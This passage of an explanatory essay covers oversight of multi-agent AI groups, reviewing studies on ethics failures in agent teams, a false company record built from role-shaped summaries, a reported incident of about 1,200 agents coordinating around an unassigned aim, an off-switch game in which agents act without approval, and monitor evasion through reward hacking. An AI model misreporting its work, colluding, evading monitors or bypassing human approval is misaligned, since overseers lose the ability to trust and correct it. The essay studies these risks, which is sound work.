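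Claude Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps, at least when its prompts told it to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group, and groups of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. When the researchers graded GPT models against OpenAI's published rules, they found a gap in only some tasks. All these models are at least several generations old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

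Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles and connections. Structure made little difference, and ethics scores depended mainly on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics. A few such agents were enough to lower the score of an otherwise normal group. In the software tasks, groups of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all did worse than one agent.

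The researchers designed the simulated tasks to make profit and ethics conflict. The results show what can happen in that situation, but they don't show how often groups cause harm in ordinary work. The business score also favoured the groups. Its rubric penalised proposals that turned to a "more ethical problem", rewarded aggressive timelines and had no explicit deduction for legal risk. Countrywide, the lender behind the loan example, paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending, so the group's plan may have been worse for business than its score suggests.

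The groups' lower ethics score on the sepsis task may come partly from a more serious attempt to meet the budget, which the task required. A program that treats everyone misses no cases, and single agents often used simple prompts that led to something close to this. Groups tried more methods and treated fewer patients.

### A false record made of reasonable steps

Rohit Krishnan ran a smaller experiment in which nobody asked for anything improper. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated repair company whose five agents handled operations, finance, customers, engineering and compliance. A medical customer had an outage, and the evidence about its cause arrived gradually.

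The cause of the outage involved a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent called the problem "release timing" and left out the decision. The engineering agent read this and wrote about the order of releases. The operations agent read that version and changed the repair job's status to monitoring. Each summary suited its author's role, but by the sixth round the company's record no longer contained the cause. The clock measuring the outage had also stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the customer to be owed a credit.

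All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round but wrote five more reports without correcting anything. A single agent given the same scenario kept the record accurate.

Krishnan does not give the number of runs, and several earlier versions of the experiment produced no false record. The agents stayed accurate when the evidence was visible early, when their prompts told them to revise old explanations, and when they could all read the same lasting memo. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The earlier versions also suggest simple ways to prevent it.

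### What the overseer lacks

The most obvious limit on oversight is time. If ten agents each send 200 messages a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each message, reading one day's messages takes nearly 17 hours. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that monitoring stops being practical when it takes longer than doing the work. A supervising model can read for longer than a person, but its context window is also limited. If ten workers each fill a window as large as the supervisor's, the supervisor's window can hold only a tenth of their combined context.

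Rauba and colleagues distinguish two things that a principal cannot see. Hidden information exists before the work begins, such as whether an agent is suited to a task or would pursue some other aim. Hidden action comes after it begins, such as when the agent skips a check or takes a shortcut. In a group with several levels, a planner is an agent to the designer and a principal to its workers, so both problems recur at every level. If a worker reports 80% of the problems it notices, and the subplanner and root planner above it each pass on 80% of the problems they receive, the designer learns of about 51% of the problems the worker noticed.

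In the theory, such losses usually come from conflicting goals. Rauba and colleagues, whose argument is theoretical and includes no experiments, concentrate on models that deceive to pursue their own aims. Krishnan's agents had no evident secret aim, but each one's role gave it a narrower goal than the company's, which was enough to make their reports misleading.

It is also hard to find out why a group made a decision. A model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer, as Rauba and colleagues note. In a group, the reason may not belong to any one agent, which makes it unclear who was responsible. No member of Krishnan's company decided to remove the cause of the outage from the record, so asking each of them would not have revealed who did it. Agents can also make decisions that belong to people, as happened when agents settled their users' conflict with a contest.

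The overseer also cannot assume that the group is still working on its assignment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident organised themselves around a shared aim that nobody had given them, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anderson suspects that such groups will tend to form around ambitious goals, because an agent that cannot reach its goal alone has more reason to recruit others, but he considers the evidence from the incident mixed.

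### Stopping one agent

An overseer who notices a problem may want to stop a single agent. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study when agents would accept this. In their model, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much its action is worth to the human, but believes the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action. The human also makes mistakes, and makes more of them as β rises. The agent prefers to wait when

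|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent therefore waits if it is uncertain enough, and acts or switches itself off if it trusts its own estimate more than the human's judgement. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group accepts oversight whenever each member would accept it alone, provided the agents' effects simply add up. Without that condition, the group may not accept oversight even if each member would.

Suppose two agents each want to change half of a program. Each change has an expected value of 1 on its own, σ is 2 and β is 1, so the limit is 2 and an agent working alone would wait for approval. But the two changes are worth an extra 3 if both happen. An agent that expects the other to go ahead therefore expects its own change to add 4, which is above the limit, so it acts without approval. The same reasoning applies to the other agent, so both acting without approval is an equilibrium.

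This theory is about agents that calculate payoffs, and language models may not behave that way. A scaffold can also stop an agent without its consent by no longer calling the model. It is harder to keep the other agents from continuing the work, because they may pick up the stopped agent's task or follow a plan it left in the shared log. To stop the work, the designer has to block the task and mark the plan as withdrawn. If it isn't clear which agents are involved, the safe choice is to pause the whole group, though a group of ten then loses ten agent-hours for every hour it waits.

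### Owners and records

Naming an owner for each decision should make it harder for everyone to leave a problem to someone else, but it is not enough. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the communication director was responsible for every final proposal, yet objections often never reached the director or had no effect. An owner needs to receive objections directly and answer each one in writing before the work goes ahead. The scaffold could deliver the objections so that other agents could not leave the objector out.

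None of these studies tested that rule. Krishnan suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the company's record accurate, which is also untested, though his single agent did keep it accurate. An owner can become overloaded, as Cursor's executor did when it had to plan, assign and review everything. Giving different decisions to different owners reduces the load, but some problems only appear when someone looks at all the parts together. An agent can't bear the consequences of a bad decision, so a person has to be answerable for the most serious decisions.

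Readable records help the owner and anyone who investigates later. Each entry should record what the agent decided, the evidence, the objections and who approved it. It should also link to the original evidence, because each summary in Krishnan's company drew on an earlier summary. A shared memo worked in his earlier trials, which is modest evidence for keeping one record that everyone can see. A shared record would also expose agents to one another's mistakes and majority opinions, so the designer has to weigh accuracy against independence.

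Agents use tokens to write such entries, but the larger burden is the human time needed to read them. METR's investigators had over 1,000 long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It would have to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether different copies colluded. Good records make this possible, but they don't let an overseer follow a group in real time.

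A monitoring model can read everything and send a person only the suspicious cases. Anderson recommends using a monitor from a different model family than the agents. He also warns against training agents to satisfy the monitor. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training can teach agents to hide it, which is a form of reward hacking. Limiting message length is also risky because agents may develop messages that people cannot understand.

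### Points where a person must approve

An approval point blocks an action until a person agrees to it. Unlike a later review, it can prevent irreversible harm, such as from deleting data or contacting an outside organisation. None of the experiments here measured how much safety human approval adds. In Shen and colleagues' software team, the approvals came from other agents, and the results show how easily a required check can become a formality.

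The cost in speed is easier to estimate. Suppose the requests arrive at random, a person needs five minutes for each on average, and the time varies in the way that standard queueing theory assumes. The average time from request to answer is then

5 minutes / (1 − share of the person's time in use)

| Requests per hour | Share of time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5.5 minutes |
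| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | No limit |

When requests arrive at ten an hour, an increase to eleven doubles the delay. The person answering them also has to sleep, so a request that arrives at 6 p.m. may wait until 9 the next morning. A group that runs for a week will go through seven such nights.

The objection that the overseer becomes the bottleneck is therefore right if every step needs approval. Cursor removed its integrator, a reviewing agent, for this reason, even though it worked around the clock. A tired person who approved everything in ten seconds would keep the queue short, but their review would be worthless.

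A more practical approach is to require approval for only a few kinds of action and let agents do other work while they wait. In the compression project, agents could test new versions freely but would need approval to publish one, buy computing time or change the verifier. If each of the ten agents makes one such request a day, the overseer spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. Many small actions could still add up to harm without any one of them needing approval, as in the divided espionage task, so the overseer would also have to check the combined result from time to time.

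### Rules the group cannot change

A group that can revise its own rules might remove the checks on it, though the evidence for this is indirect. The Claude agents in Emergence AI's simulated town approved nearly every law they voted on. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents excluded objectors without changing any rules, by choosing whom to email.

The designer could let agents change how they divide tasks or organise notes, but keep control of the agents' permissions, the permanent log, the approval points and the tests. The scaffold would have to enforce these limits, since agents can ignore an instruction in a prompt. The designer should also keep control of the channel for objections, because the consultancy's informal changes affected that channel most.

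Fixed rules can slow a group down when they turn out to be wrong, as the Tang China rules did when the reviewer kept rejecting work. Human decisions about rules delay a group less than human decisions about actions, because the group should need new rules much less often. An exception that expires after a few hours would let the work continue without giving the group permanent control over its rules.

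### Testing the whole group

Testing a group before it starts work is the best supported of these measures. The uneven results with Opus 4.5 show why a designer needs to test. The test should use the same model, prompts, tools and communication channels as the real group, and include tasks where a harmful shortcut would raise the score.

Testing a group for rare failures is expensive. If a group passes 50 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, with 95% confidence. Fifty week-long runs of a ten-agent group would take 84,000 agent-hours and cost about $1.8 million at $22 per agent-hour, the cost of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Shorter tests are cheaper but can miss problems that develop over several days, such as a false record that later agents inherit.

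These tests delay the start of a run, and cause another delay whenever the designer changes the model or an important rule, but they don't make the group wait for the overseer while it works. A company that releases a new model every few months may not finish a long series of tests before the results are out of date. One compromise is to test short versions of the most dangerous situations before each change and run the full-length test less often.

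### Written constitutions

A constitution sets out what a group may not do, whatever its task. The most direct test of one is a simulation in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026). A Llama model proposed campaigns to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. The agents responded according to a formula and were not language models. The constitution banned fear, exaggeration, misleading claims and excessive intensity, and the researchers made 70% of the candidate campaigns break it.

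The combined score was cooperation multiplied by measures of the agents' autonomy, the honesty of the information they received and the fairness of their treatment, so a campaign that did badly on any of the four got a low score.

| System | Cooperation | Autonomy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Filter that rejects banned campaigns | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.733 |
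| Full system | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.741 |

The full system also weighed the permitted campaigns against one another and weakened their effect on the agents. It reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for the simple filter. The filter alone achieved over 90% of the full system's improvement in the combined score. The remaining difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the amount the scores fluctuate from one step to the next, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more complicated system.

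Part of the result also follows from the equations, because De Curtò and de Zarzà calculated autonomy as falling with exposure to the campaigns, and the full system directly reduced that exposure. Real agents might respond differently. Claude's training already included a constitution, but the Opus 4.1 groups departed from it more than single agents did. A designer therefore can't rely on each agent having learned the rules and has to check what the group produces.

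An automatic filter can check every message or action without making anyone wait for a person. It can easily catch a banned word, but recognising a misleading claim requires judgement and possibly knowledge held by another agent. If the filter sends every doubtful case to the overseer, a queue builds up again for the overseer. If it allows them all, a group can stay within the written rules and still produce something like the repair company's record, which was false as a whole even though each entry was defensible.
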